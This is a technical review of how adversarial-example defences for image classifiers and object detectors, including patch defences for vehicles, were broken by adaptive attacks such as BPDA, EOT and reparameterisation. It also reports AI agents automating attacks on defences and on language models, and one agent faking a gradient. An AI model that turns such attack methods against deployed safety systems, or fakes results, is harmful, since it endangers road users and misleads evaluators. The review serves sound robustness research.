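An attack on a random defence can be much stronger if it draws new random samples at each step. One defence resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and pads it at random to 331. Its developers attacked it with a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, and accuracy under their strongest attack was 32.8%. They dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an image as fooled only if the classifier mislabelled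 it all ten times they tested it. They concluded that the developers' attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. AdROD is also a random defence, generating new detectors for every frame, so an attack on it should draw new sample detectors at each step.

Just ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that switches off random neurons. Its developers had tested it only with a single-step attack. EOT multiplies the computation an attack needs, but Athalye and colleagues don't count that as a defence. They regard two systems as equally robust if both are equally easy to fool, even if the attack takes one second on the first and ten on the second.

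### Vanishing or exploding gradients and reparameterisation

A defence may also run a long loop before it classifies an input, for instance to search for a clean version of it. Backpropagation then multiplies together one slope for each round of the loop. If every slope were 0.5, the product after 50 rounds would be about $10^{-15}$, which is too small for an attacker to use, and if every slope were 1.5, it would be over 600 million, which is too large.

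Defense-GAN has such a loop. Its generator $G$ is a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a handwritten digit. The defence searches for the $z$ whose picture is closest to the input, then classifies that picture instead. The developers expected the generator to produce only normal digits, so that any adversarial change would be lost.

Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is a differentiable function whose outputs the defence leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The gradient of $f(h(z))$ then contains no loop. For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself, and the attacker solves

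$$\min_z\; \|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the picture close to the original digit, $\ell$ is small when the classifier errs, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. This search succeeded every time, and the pictures differed from the originals by 0.0027 on average, compared with 0.0019 for an attack on the undefended classifier. The generator can evidently draw digits that fool the classifier, so the idea behind the defence is wrong.

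This attack nevertheless failed against the real Defense-GAN, whose imprecise search shifts the attacker's pictures slightly and spoils them. Athalye and colleagues then switched to BPDA, which succeeded 45% of the time. They describe the principle as having 0% accuracy, but a buyer would have the real system, which kept 55% accuracy under the best attack. BPDA did more damage to PixelDefend, a similar defence, reducing its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 46% its developers claimed to 9%. They had dismissed the idea of an attack on the whole system, partly because of vanishing gradients.

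### Nine defences from one conference

All of these defences come from one study, in which Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose papers that argued for robustness to a white-box attacker without a mathematical proof, although the developers of the LID detector had not offered it as a defence. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially, while keeping to each paper's own threat model.

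| Defence | Gradient problem | Images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| LID detector | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input filters | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
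| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so 5% and 9% are no better than chance. The 15% for cascade adversarial training is worse than it looks, because the attacker could change each pixel only half as much as in the other CIFAR-10 tests.

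Adversarial training held up in the sense that no attack pushed its accuracy below what its developers had claimed. The attacks still fooled it on more than half of the images. It chooses the network's weights $\theta$ by solving

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^N} \ell(x+\delta;\, y;\, F_\theta)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker could make within the limit $\epsilon$, and the developers approximate it by running PGD on every training image. This procedure does not hide the gradient. The attacks succeeded on many images, which suggests the gradients were useful. The developers had also already run all the checks for masked gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

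Athalye and colleagues note, though, that training on one kind of change gives only limited robustness to others, and that earlier researchers had found the method hard to apply at the scale of ImageNet. A vehicle's detector trained on faint noise may therefore not resist a bright patch.

Three of the other papers proposed adding adversarial training to their defence. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%. BPDA cut this to 30%, well below the 47% of adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the combined model on images from a weak attack, and it had learned to resist only that attack.

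### Thirteen defences that had mostly faced adaptive attacks

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Yet they broke thirteen recent defences with existing techniques. They thought developers already had good enough tools but used them badly.

Some defences still broke the attacker's gradients, and k-Winners-Take-All did so on purpose. Each layer of its network keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the image changes which values are kept and the output jumps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps and gave the overall slope around the image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0%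 to 0.16%.

Other evaluations went wrong for simpler reasons. The robust sparse Fourier transform is a filter that compresses an image, keeps only its strongest frequency components and rebuilds it before classification. Its developers optimised adversarial images against the classifier alone, then passed them through the filter and found that most of the attacks no longer worked. Tramèr and colleagues included the filter in the attack, which took little work because every step was already differentiable, and ran a published attack on the filter and classifier together. The attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 that other researchers had reported for a classifier with no filter.

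A subtler mistake is to optimise a loss that can improve without bringing the attack any closer to success. The temporal-dependency defence illustrates how easily this can happen. It protects speech recognition and resembles a check between video frames. The software transcribes a whole recording $x$ and then just its opening part, $x_{pre}$. For ordinary speech, the short transcript matches the start of the long one. An adversarial recording usually depends on the whole signal, so its opening part transcribes as something else and the software raises an alarm.

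To get past both the recogniser and the check, Tramèr and colleagues chose a target sentence $s$ and minimised

$$L(x') = L(f(x'),\, s) + L(f(x'_{pre}),\, s_{pre})$$

where $s_{pre}$ is the opening part of the target sentence. Suppose the target is "open the door" and, halfway through the optimisation, the recogniser transcribes the whole recording as "oven a floor". An attacker could aim the opening part at "oven", since the check compares it with the current transcript. But the first term is pushing the whole recording towards "open", so the two terms would pull against each other. Aiming both at the final target removes the conflict. The attack fooled the recogniser and the check every time, and it also worked when the defence chose the length of the opening part at random. The median change to the sound wave was 46 units on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for an undefended recogniser.

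The developers of the defence had tried three adaptive attacks, and one used nearly the same loss. Tramèr and colleagues suspected an error because that attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. An attacker with no limit can always succeed, for example by drowning the speech in noise. They guess that the attack's code was at fault, but the developers had not released it, so nobody has confirmed the cause.

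The developers' attack on asymmetrical adversarial training maximised a loss that did not match success. The defence has a classifier and one detector per class. If the classifier labels an image "cat", the cat detector accepts or rejects it. The attack first fooled the classifier, then maximised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. It could therefore make the classifier label a ship "cat", then use its remaining changes to raise the dog detector's score, which has no effect on whether the image is accepted. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time, fooled the classifier into choosing it, raised only that class's detector score, and kept the best result over all nine wrong classes. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

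They had expected this defence to survive because its design was simple and its gradients looked healthy. Doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point, so they stopped at 11%. They think a much stronger attack is unlikely but can't rule one out.

These accuracies are out of date because they come from small classifiers from before 2021, but developers still test defences with weak attacks. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of defences for AI agents, reports that most evaluations in that field still use static attacks. It also reports that new defences across machine learning commonly fail soon after release because their developers hadn't tested them thoroughly against adaptive attacks.

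### How much of an adaptive attack a program can do

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needed its own analysis. In the same year, Croce and Hein tried to automate at least the tuning of attacks (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so it can succeed when the gradient is useless.

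The two versions of PGD fix common causes of failure, including a poorly chosen step size. When Tramèr and colleagues attacked an ensemble of classifiers, tripling the step size alone lowered its accuracy from 48% to 26%. AutoAttack starts with large steps and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best image it has found.

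Another cause is the usual loss, cross-entropy. If $z_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$ and $p_i$ the corresponding probability, the gradient of this loss for the correct class $y$ is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\, \nabla_x z_i$$

When the classifier is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the whole gradient disappears. A developer can cause this by accident just by making all the scores larger. Take three classes with scores 9, 6 and 3, where the first is correct. Its probability is about 0.95, and the gradient is usable. Multiply the scores by 100 and the classifier makes the same decisions, but the probability is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio,

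$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{m - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

where $m$ is the highest score among the wrong classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. It equals (6 − 9)/(9 − 3) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −300/600 = −0.5 after it. (AutoAttack itself uses a variant that aims at each wrong class in turn.)

Croce and Hein ran the package on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the developers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10% lower for 13. They offer the package as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

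RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by this test. On its CIFAR-10 track, AutoAttack may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, according to CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks*. Because the images, the limit and the attack are fixed, readers can compare defences from different papers, which they could not do when every developer chose their own attack.

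However, AutoAttack is still a standard attack and can miss weaknesses that only a special loss would expose. This helps explain why the tool in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* beat it on some defences. In *AttackBench*, Cinà and colleagues compared more than 100 implementations of gradient-based attacks and found that only a few outperformed the rest. They advise developers to try attacks other than the ones papers normally use.

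A leaderboard position also covers only one kind of change to the image. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths each. The models did worse than random guessing when scored by their worst result across the attacks. The CIFAR-10 track uses faint changes to small photographs and has no patches, object boxes or trackers. A vehicle developer can learn something about a classifier's training from a high rank there, but very little about whether the car will detect a stop sign with a patch on it.

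More recently, researchers have given the whole task to AI agents. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) contains 51 working implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent, a language model that can write and run code, receives a defence's code and 1,000 images. It must return altered versions of the images, and succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on them is less than half its accuracy on clean images. The agent first gets the defence to run, then makes it differentiable, tries a single gradient step, and finally extends this to PGD.

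Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave newer results in the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* in July 2025. The table combines both versions.

| Agent | Published defences broken | Simplified defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Agents did far better on the tidy exercises than on real research code, and some of their failures had nothing to do with how robust the defences were. In the earlier tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that the old version doesn't have.

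The other failures resemble the problems of 2018. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 published defences to run and made 22 of them differentiable. When it failed to make a defence differentiable, it was usually because part of the defence had no obvious smooth substitute, which is the problem BPDA addresses. In one case an agent supplied a made-up gradient that was the sum of the pixel values. The single gradient step worked on 13 defences and the full attack on 11. Where the gradient existed but pointed the wrong way, the agent never found a correct fix. Giving agents the published paper that had broken the defence didn't help much.

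These results date from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents working without human help devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Those attacks change text, not images, and the agents did much worse without a library of earlier attacks to build on. It now seems possible to automate adaptive attacks at least in part, but no published tool breaks every defence that human experts have broken.

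Automated attacks are cheap. In the March 2025 tests, Carlini and colleagues spent between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. An assessor can therefore run an agent before paying an expert, who may not be needed if the agent breaks the defence within the defence's threat model. If the agent fails, the expert should first check its logs to see whether it ever had a working gradient.

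## Patch defences for object detectors under fixed and adaptive attack

Patch defences have failed in much the same way as the defences that Athalye, Tramèr and their colleagues broke. The first patch defences to fail were two filters for image classifiers.

### Two early filters

Local Gradient Smoothing (LGS) assumes that neighbouring pixels differ more sharply inside a patch than elsewhere. It scores how abruptly the image changes at each pixel, ignores low scores, and darkens the pixels with high ones:

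$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \lambda\, g(x))$$

Here $g(x)$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the filter. With $\lambda = 1$, a pixel of brightness 0.8 in a busy region with a score of 0.9 becomes 0.08, while an equally bright pixel in a flat area of sky has a score of 0 and stays at 0.8.

Digital Watermarking (DW) uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to measure how strongly each pixel affects that loss, then masks dense clusters of influential pixels. Its developer reported 63% accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image and a 12% drop in accuracy on clean images.

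Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, attacked both filters on ImageNet photographs, using the same classifiers as the filters' developers. They first ran a standard gradient attack that ignored the filter and got roughly the accuracy the developers had reported. Then they included the filter in the attack. For DW, they used BPDA and treated the filter as the identity function on the backward pass. For LGS, they backpropagated through the formula above. Its thresholding step has no useful gradient, but the multiplication provided enough gradient for the attack.

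| Patch size in pixels | LGS, attack ignores filter | LGS, attack includes filter | DW, attack ignores filter | DW, attack includes filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

The percentages are the classifier's accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell this far even though the attacker could place patches only in the corners of the image. LGS's developers had claimed that it resisted BPDA.

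Smooth patches also get past local gradients smoothing (LGS), but they are weaker to begin with. Wu and colleagues tested ordinary and smooth SysAdv patches on stop signs. Against the undefended detector, the ordinary patch had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.728 and the smooth one 0.375. LGS lowered the ordinary patch's ASR to 0.521 but raised the smooth patch's to 0.414. An attacker who had both would still choose the ordinary patch.

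### A stored suite of 94 patches

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 defences, including LGS, on a common set of images. Two, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, offer mathematical guarantees. The other nine look for the patch and remove it.

The team built the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset. They ran 13 attacks on 11 detectors, though not in every combination, and obtained 94 patches, most of them meant to hide people. They pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, for a total of 94,000 images. The photographs come from COCO and from INRIA-Person, a set of pedestrian pictures. Neither source is a driving dataset, and all images are only 416 by 416 pixels.

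APDE is a fixed test suite for the defences, because none of its stored patches take them into account. Zheng and colleagues describe the set as a worst case because each patch attacks the detector it was optimised against, but it is a worst case only for the undefended detector.

The table gives AP for detecting people, in percent. The lowest AP is the worst result for any detector and attack.

| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP, patched images | Lowest AP | AP, clean images | Seconds per image |
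|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.74 | | 92.70 | |
| NutNet | Regions that a network trained on clean images rebuilds badly | 76.53 | 55.79 | 89.41 | 0.07 |
| PAD | Regions unlike their surroundings | 76.12 | 40.99 | 91.41 | 32.10 |
| NAPGuard | Patches, using a detector trained on them | 75.94 | 46.93 | 92.68 | 0.46 |
| LGS, modified | Abrupt pixel changes | 71.58 | 29.55 | 86.64 | 0.83 |
| Adyolo | Patches, as an extra class in a YOLO detector | 63.12 | 26.59 | 92.69 | 0.06 |
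| SAC | Patch outlines, using a trained segmenter | 60.88 | 20.62 | 92.70 | 0.04 |
| Jedi | Regions with high entropy (little regularity) | 58.85 | 18.96 | 87.86 | 3.42 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong activations inside the detector | 56.71 | 6.43 | 90.99 | 0.42 |
| DIFFender | Regions that a diffusion model identifies and repaints | 56.23 | 11.98 | 86.55 | 12.24 |

The top three defences are less than a point apart on mean AP, so their order means little. Their worst cases differ more, and PAD takes half a minute per image, which is too slow for a moving car. According to its supplement, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested modified versions of two of the lower entries, LGS and DIFFender. It replaced LGS's smoothing with a solid fill to match the other defences, and rewrote part of DIFFender because the published code was incomplete. DIFFender's low score may partly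 reflect that rewrite.

A defence can find patches accurately and still be poor at restoring detection, or the other way round. Against patches from the AdvPatch attack, NAPGuard's masks had an IoU of 65% with the true patches and NutNet's only 21%, yet they raised AP by almost the same amount, 40 and 38 points. For example, a defence that blacked out a 1,000-pixel patch and 3,000 pixels of wall beside it would have an IoU of just 25%, but it would remove the whole attack without covering anything needed for detection.

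The extra masking does matter when it covers the person, as PAD's tends to. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches, photographed them with a phone from 3 to 9 metres away, and found that several weaker defences outperformed PAD. They conclude that developers should report the AP of the attacked object instead of patch-detection accuracy. This seems right, and it means several published patch-detection scores are poor evidence of robustness.

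The choice of measure also changes the conclusion about natural-looking patches. Two of the attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, produce patches that look like a picture of a dog. Most defences hardly improved AP against them, which Zheng and colleagues count as a failure of the defences, but these patches did little damage even to undefended detectors, whose AP stayed above 71. For each of the six defences (out of nine) with detailed results by attack, the lowest AP came from an ordinary, noisy-looking patch. SAC, for example, had an AP of 73.47 under GNAP and 48.79 under the noisier T-SEA. An attacker who only wants to hide a person should therefore still choose a noisy patch, though a dog patch would make sense if people might notice a noisy one and remove it.

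### Retraining on the suite

Training on more varied patches could considerably improve three defences. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on 60% of APDE and report an average gain of 15.09 points of AP. But 60% of the set is 56,400 images, or 56.4 patches at 1,000 images each, so the team cannot have split it by whole patches. At least one patch, and probably most, appears in both the training and test images.

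Results on two attacks that the team kept out of the training set are therefore more informative.

| Defence | AdvCloak, before | AdvCloak, after | AdvTshirt, before | AdvTshirt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 | 71.29 | 34.27 | 64.47 |
| Adyolo | 18.29 | 22.36 | 8.19 | 37.53 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 | 73.16 | 50.21 | 70.89 |

SAC's very large gain on AdvCloak suggests that the original version had not been trained on similar patches. The choice of training set also matters, since retraining NAPGuard on *APRICOT* lowered its AP on AdvCloak from 52.21 to 43.85. This may be partly because *APRICOT*'s patches create false objects instead of hiding real ones.

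Retraining helps against an attacker who uses a known method or a similar one. The two held-out attacks still targeted undefended detectors, so the gains don't show how well the retrained defences would work against a patch optimised to get past them.

### Adaptive attacks on each defence

Zheng and colleagues did run adaptive attacks on the original versions. The supplement explains how they built each one.

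| Defence | Adaptive attack | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | The developers' own | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | The developers' own | More vulnerable than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | The developers' own | Relatively robust |
| Zmask and Jedi | The developers' own | Relatively robust |
| Adyolo and NAPGuard | The patch must also lower the patch detector's score | Vulnerable |
| LGS | The patch must also be smooth | More easily bypassed |
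| PAD | The patch must also resemble its surroundings | Largely unaffected |

From these results, Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences resist attacks better if they use complex or random models, or if they target a property that every effective patch has. As examples of the second kind, Jedi looks for high entropy and Zmask for unusually strong activations. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch without these properties no longer fools the detector, which would limit the patches an attacker can use successfully.

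They explain the results for PAD and DIFFender only by the difficulty of searching for a patch. PAD relies on the Segment Anything Model, a large general-purpose network for outlining objects, and they say its complexity makes gradients hard to optimise. DIFFender's diffusion model behaves randomly, which makes a patch harder to train. Athalye and colleagues described these same conditions as signs of obfuscated gradients, so the attacks may have been too weak.

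"Relatively robust" also describes how much further a defence's AP falls under adaptive attack, and some defences already had low AP before that. DIFFender's mean AP on the stored patches was 56.23, and Zmask's worst result was 6.43. An attacker may not need an adaptive attack against either defence.

For five of the nine defences, the team reused attacks written by the developers of those defences. Tramèr and colleagues had found such attacks unreliable, so results from other teams are a useful check.

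### Later attacks on SAC, Jedi and NAPGuard

In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) designed new attacks on several of these defences, placing each defence in front of the same adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. They attacked SAC and Jedi using BPDA with the identity function, and LGS by backpropagating through the filter. For NAPGuard, they added a loss term for its patch detector.

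The table gives AP for detecting people under adaptive attack. AdvPatch is a patch on a held-up board, AdvTshirt covers a larger area of a shirt, and AdvTexture repeats a pattern over all of a person's clothing.

| Defence added to the trained detector | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.46 | 9.59 | 29.08 |
| SAC | 55.46 | 9.01 | 26.05 |
| Jedi | 72.04 | 30.17 | 28.59 |
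| LGS | 63.27 | 35.41 | 44.63 |
| NAPGuard | 82.13 | 36.84 | 27.57 |
| ASD | 88.00 | 62.04 | 70.08 |

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still lists SAC as robust "even under strong adaptive attacks", as SAC's developers found on COCO and on xView, a set of satellite images. Two later teams have now bypassed it with adaptive attacks. SAC can also fail against attacks that were not adapted to it. When Wu and colleagues tested four stop-sign attacks made for an undefended detector, the attack success rate with SAC matched the undefended rate to three decimal places every time, apparently because the segmenter never flagged the patches. On square patches attached to people, however, SAC cut the rate from 0.587 to 0.124, so an attacker can evade it by choosing a kind of patch it does not recognise.

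NAPGuard's effectiveness also depends on the attack. It held AP at 82.13 against AdvPatch, but against AdvTexture it did slightly worse than no defence. Jedi still helped somewhat against the two patches but not against the texture. This partly supports the argument that low-entropy patches are weak, but the support does not extend to textures.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues' own defence, Adversarial Spectrum Defense (ASD), combines blurring with adversarial training. It measures how strongly brightness varies at several scales, from fine grain to broad blotches, and blurs areas where the variation exceeds a threshold. An attacker can escape the blur by using a low-contrast pattern. The adversarial training is meant to counter this, because such a pattern changes the image only slightly and the training prepares the detector for small changes.

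They tested this with three attacks. One followed the gradient through the whole defence, another penalised variation in brightness, and the last restricted the patch to a narrow range of greys that ASD would not flag. With an ordinary detector behind ASD, the narrow-range patch was by far the strongest attack and reduced AP to 58.78. With the adversarially trained detector, it was the weakest attack, with AP at 92.71, and the brightness penalty was the strongest, with AP at 88.00. So an evaluator can't choose the attack before seeing the complete system, because replacing one component can turn the strongest attack into the weakest.

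The reasoning behind ASD is more persuasive than an appeal to difficult gradients, and the result is consistent with it. But the developers wrote all three attacks themselves and tried only one weight for the brightness penalty. An attacker would tune that weight, perhaps starting with a strong penalty to get past the blur and reducing it later.

### Whether complex and random defences resist better

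Zhang, Chang and colleagues did not test PAD, the defence that performed best in Zheng and colleagues' adaptive tests. PAD's segmenter is a neural network, so an attacker can in principle compute gradients through it. The steps that turn its segments into a mask are presumably the obstacle, but BPDA is designed to get past such steps. Zheng and colleagues instead required the patch to blend into its surroundings. This is a reasonable guess at PAD's weakness but a narrow test. The requirement may have reduced the patch's effectiveness more than it reduced PAD's.

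PAD can also fail against patches that were not adapted to it. Cao and colleagues tested it on driving-scene patches they had optimised against an undefended YOLOv2 detector. On two of five image sets, PAD raised the share of pedestrians who were completely hidden from the detector, from 38% to 51% and from 43% to 48%. On the other three, it lowered the share by only three to six percentage points. In the high-resolution images, it often missed the patch or found just a small part of it, and it sometimes masked buildings behind the pedestrians.

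Cao and colleagues say that PAD did well on INRIA-Person because its developers had trained it on that set. This is doubtful because PAD needs no training. Patch size may explain the difference better, since pedestrians in their driving images are often small. Either way, PAD's high AP on APDE does not carry over to these scenes, and an attacker does not need to study PAD to defeat it there.

DIFFender's supposed advantage is randomness, which researchers have studied in diffusion-based purification, a related defence for classifiers. Purification adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise in small steps. Ideally, this also removes whatever the attacker added.

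AutoAttack did poorly against defences that purify inputs with a diffusion model. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes this to vanishing or exploding gradients, the memory needed to backpropagate through many purification steps, and the randomness of those steps. Its attack computes the gradient one segment at a time to save memory, and adds a loss that disturbs the intermediate steps. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that even PGD combined with EOT succeeded more often than AutoAttack, so an evaluation using AutoAttack alone would have overestimated these defences.

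Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attribute the apparent robustness of diffusion-based purification to inaccurate gradients and a flaw in how developers count successes. The defence is random, so the same attacked image may fail on one run and succeed on the next, but developers had typically run it once. If the defence stops an image 90% of the time, one run gives an apparent robustness of 90%, but an attacker who submits the image ten times gets through at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. According to *DiffBreak*, the defence collapses once the evaluator allows for randomness and repeated attempts.

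A car's camera sees a patched sign in many frames, each with a new random draw. The patch must work in most of them to hide the sign for long enough to prevent braking, so repeated attempts favour the defender, provided that failures in neighbouring frames are not too closely linked. Repeated attempts favour the attacker if one false detection is enough to trigger a dangerous response.

*TARO* (2026) reports that the *DiffBreak* attack reduced the accuracy of two standard purification defences to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. TARO, a new variant of purification, kept substantially more accuracy, but limited resources restricted the test to three trials of 64 images each.

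All of these experiments attacked classifiers by changing the whole image, so they don't prove that a patch can defeat DIFFender. But they undermine the reason for expecting it to resist, because purification had the same randomness and awkward gradients, and better attacks overcame both. On this evidence, an assessor should give a defence no credit for complexity or randomness alone.

### AdROD's changing detectors

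AdROD relies on randomness more heavily than DIFFender does, and Wu and colleagues tested it with adaptive attacks of their own. It starts with an ordinary detector, the base detector, and uses a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs weights for another network. For a layer with weights $\Theta$, the hypernetwork turns a random vector $z$ into two small matrices and adds their product:

$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

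Using small matrices keeps the parameter count to about 10 million, compared with 635 million for a hypernetwork that generates all the weights of the same YOLO detector. The vector $z$ also determines how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each 4 × 4 block of the image, and the new detector has learned to process images shuffled that way. The pixels of a patch that fools one detector may therefore be arranged quite differently in the next detector's input.

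Both kinds of variation are needed. On photographs of stop signs, the ASR was 0.728 without a defence, 0.613 with new weights alone, 0.498 with shuffling alone and 0.195 with both. Shuffling the pixels for a detector not trained on shuffled images raised the ASR to 0.834.

AdROD has two modes. AdROD-I generates ten detectors for every frame and combines their results with those of the base detector. It accepts any box with a confidence of at least 0.5. It also keeps weaker boxes if they are among the ten on which the detectors disagree most, since a patch is likely to fool some detectors but not others. AdROD-II normally runs only the base detector and a tracker, and starts generating detectors when a tracked object abruptly disappears for three frames.

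Across ten types of patch on signs, people, traffic lights and cars, AdROD-I had an ASR between 0.088 and 0.288, compared with 0.375 to 0.913 for the undefended detector. A detector adversarially trained on stop-sign patches did slightly better than AdROD-I on all four stop-sign attacks, but its ASR on people was as high as 0.676. AdROD-I was trained without patches, and its results varied much less between targets. All the patches in these tests were aimed at the undefended detector.

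### Adaptive attacks on AdROD

In the adaptive tests, the attacker may know everything about AdROD except the random vectors it will draw when used on the road. At each step, the attacker assembles a few sample detectors, applies their shuffling to the image, and lowers the hiding loss averaged over those samples and the base detector. Wu and colleagues varied what the attacker could use.

| What the attacker has | ASR with 2 samples | ASR with 10 samples |
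|---|---|---|
| Base detector only | 0.195 (no samples) | 0.195 (no samples) |
| Base detector and previously generated weights | 0.241 | 0.184 |
| Base detector and hypernetwork | 0.257 | 0.153 |
| All of these | 0.245 | 0.169 |

All the ten-sample patches did worse than the patch that ignored AdROD, but a fully informed attacker could reuse any patch in the table. That attacker's ASR is therefore at least 0.257, not the 0.169 or 0.245 in the last row. The increase from 0.195 to 0.257 is about 16 signs out of roughly 256. Each figure has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

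Wu and colleagues attribute the weak ten-sample results to the difficulty of fooling so many detectors at once. They also note that the two-sample patches still worked well on the base detector, with an ASR of about 0.62, and far less well on AdROD. This is evidence that AdROD blocks many working patches.

The ten-sample results also give a rough estimate of how often AdROD misses a sign that the base detector has missed. AdROD-I adds the base detector's boxes to its output, so an attack will almost always fail if the base detector sees the sign. The estimate is therefore AdROD's ASR divided by the base detector's.

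| Patch optimised against | ASR, base detector | ASR, AdROD-I | AdROD-I divided by base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base detector only | 0.728 | 0.195 | 27% |
| Base detector and 2 samples | 0.621 | 0.257 | 41% |
| Base detector and 10 samples | 0.222 | 0.153 | 69% |

The ten-sample patch seems to have been the best of the three at fooling the generated detectors, but the base detector still saw the sign in 78% of the images. This could be a side effect of the averaging. If every detector counts equally, the base detector has a third of the weight with two samples and only an eleventh with ten, although the attack can hardly succeed without fooling it. An attacker could keep the ten samples and give the base detector more weight. The published figures don't show whether the combined attack would then do much better than 0.257, or whether fooling the base detector really conflicts with fooling the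 generated ones, as Wu and colleagues believe.

The average is also a poor measure of success because one confident detector is enough to restore the sign. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two patches are each tested on ten generated detectors. The first patch lowers the sign's confidence to 0.2 on nine detectors and leaves it at 0.9 on the tenth, for an average of 0.27. The second lowers it to 0.28 on all ten. The first patch has the lower averaged loss, but it fails because the tenth detector detects the sign. The second would succeed if the base detector also missed the sign, because every confidence is below the threshold of 0.3. Attacking the most confident sampled detector at each step would target the actual condition for success.

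Wu and colleagues' second adaptive attack aimed at AdROD-I's rule for keeping boxes on which the detectors disagree. They added a penalty for disagreement to the hiding loss:

$$L = L_{hide} + \alpha_{dis} \cdot \mathrm{Var}(o_1, \ldots, o_S)$$

Here $o_i$ is the sign's objectness score from sample $i$, $S$ is the number of samples, and $\alpha_{dis}$ sets the strength of the penalty. They started from the attack that had reached 0.257 and tried six strengths between 0.1 and 100, all of which lowered the ASR. They explain that the goal of hiding the sign conflicts with the goal of making the detectors agree.

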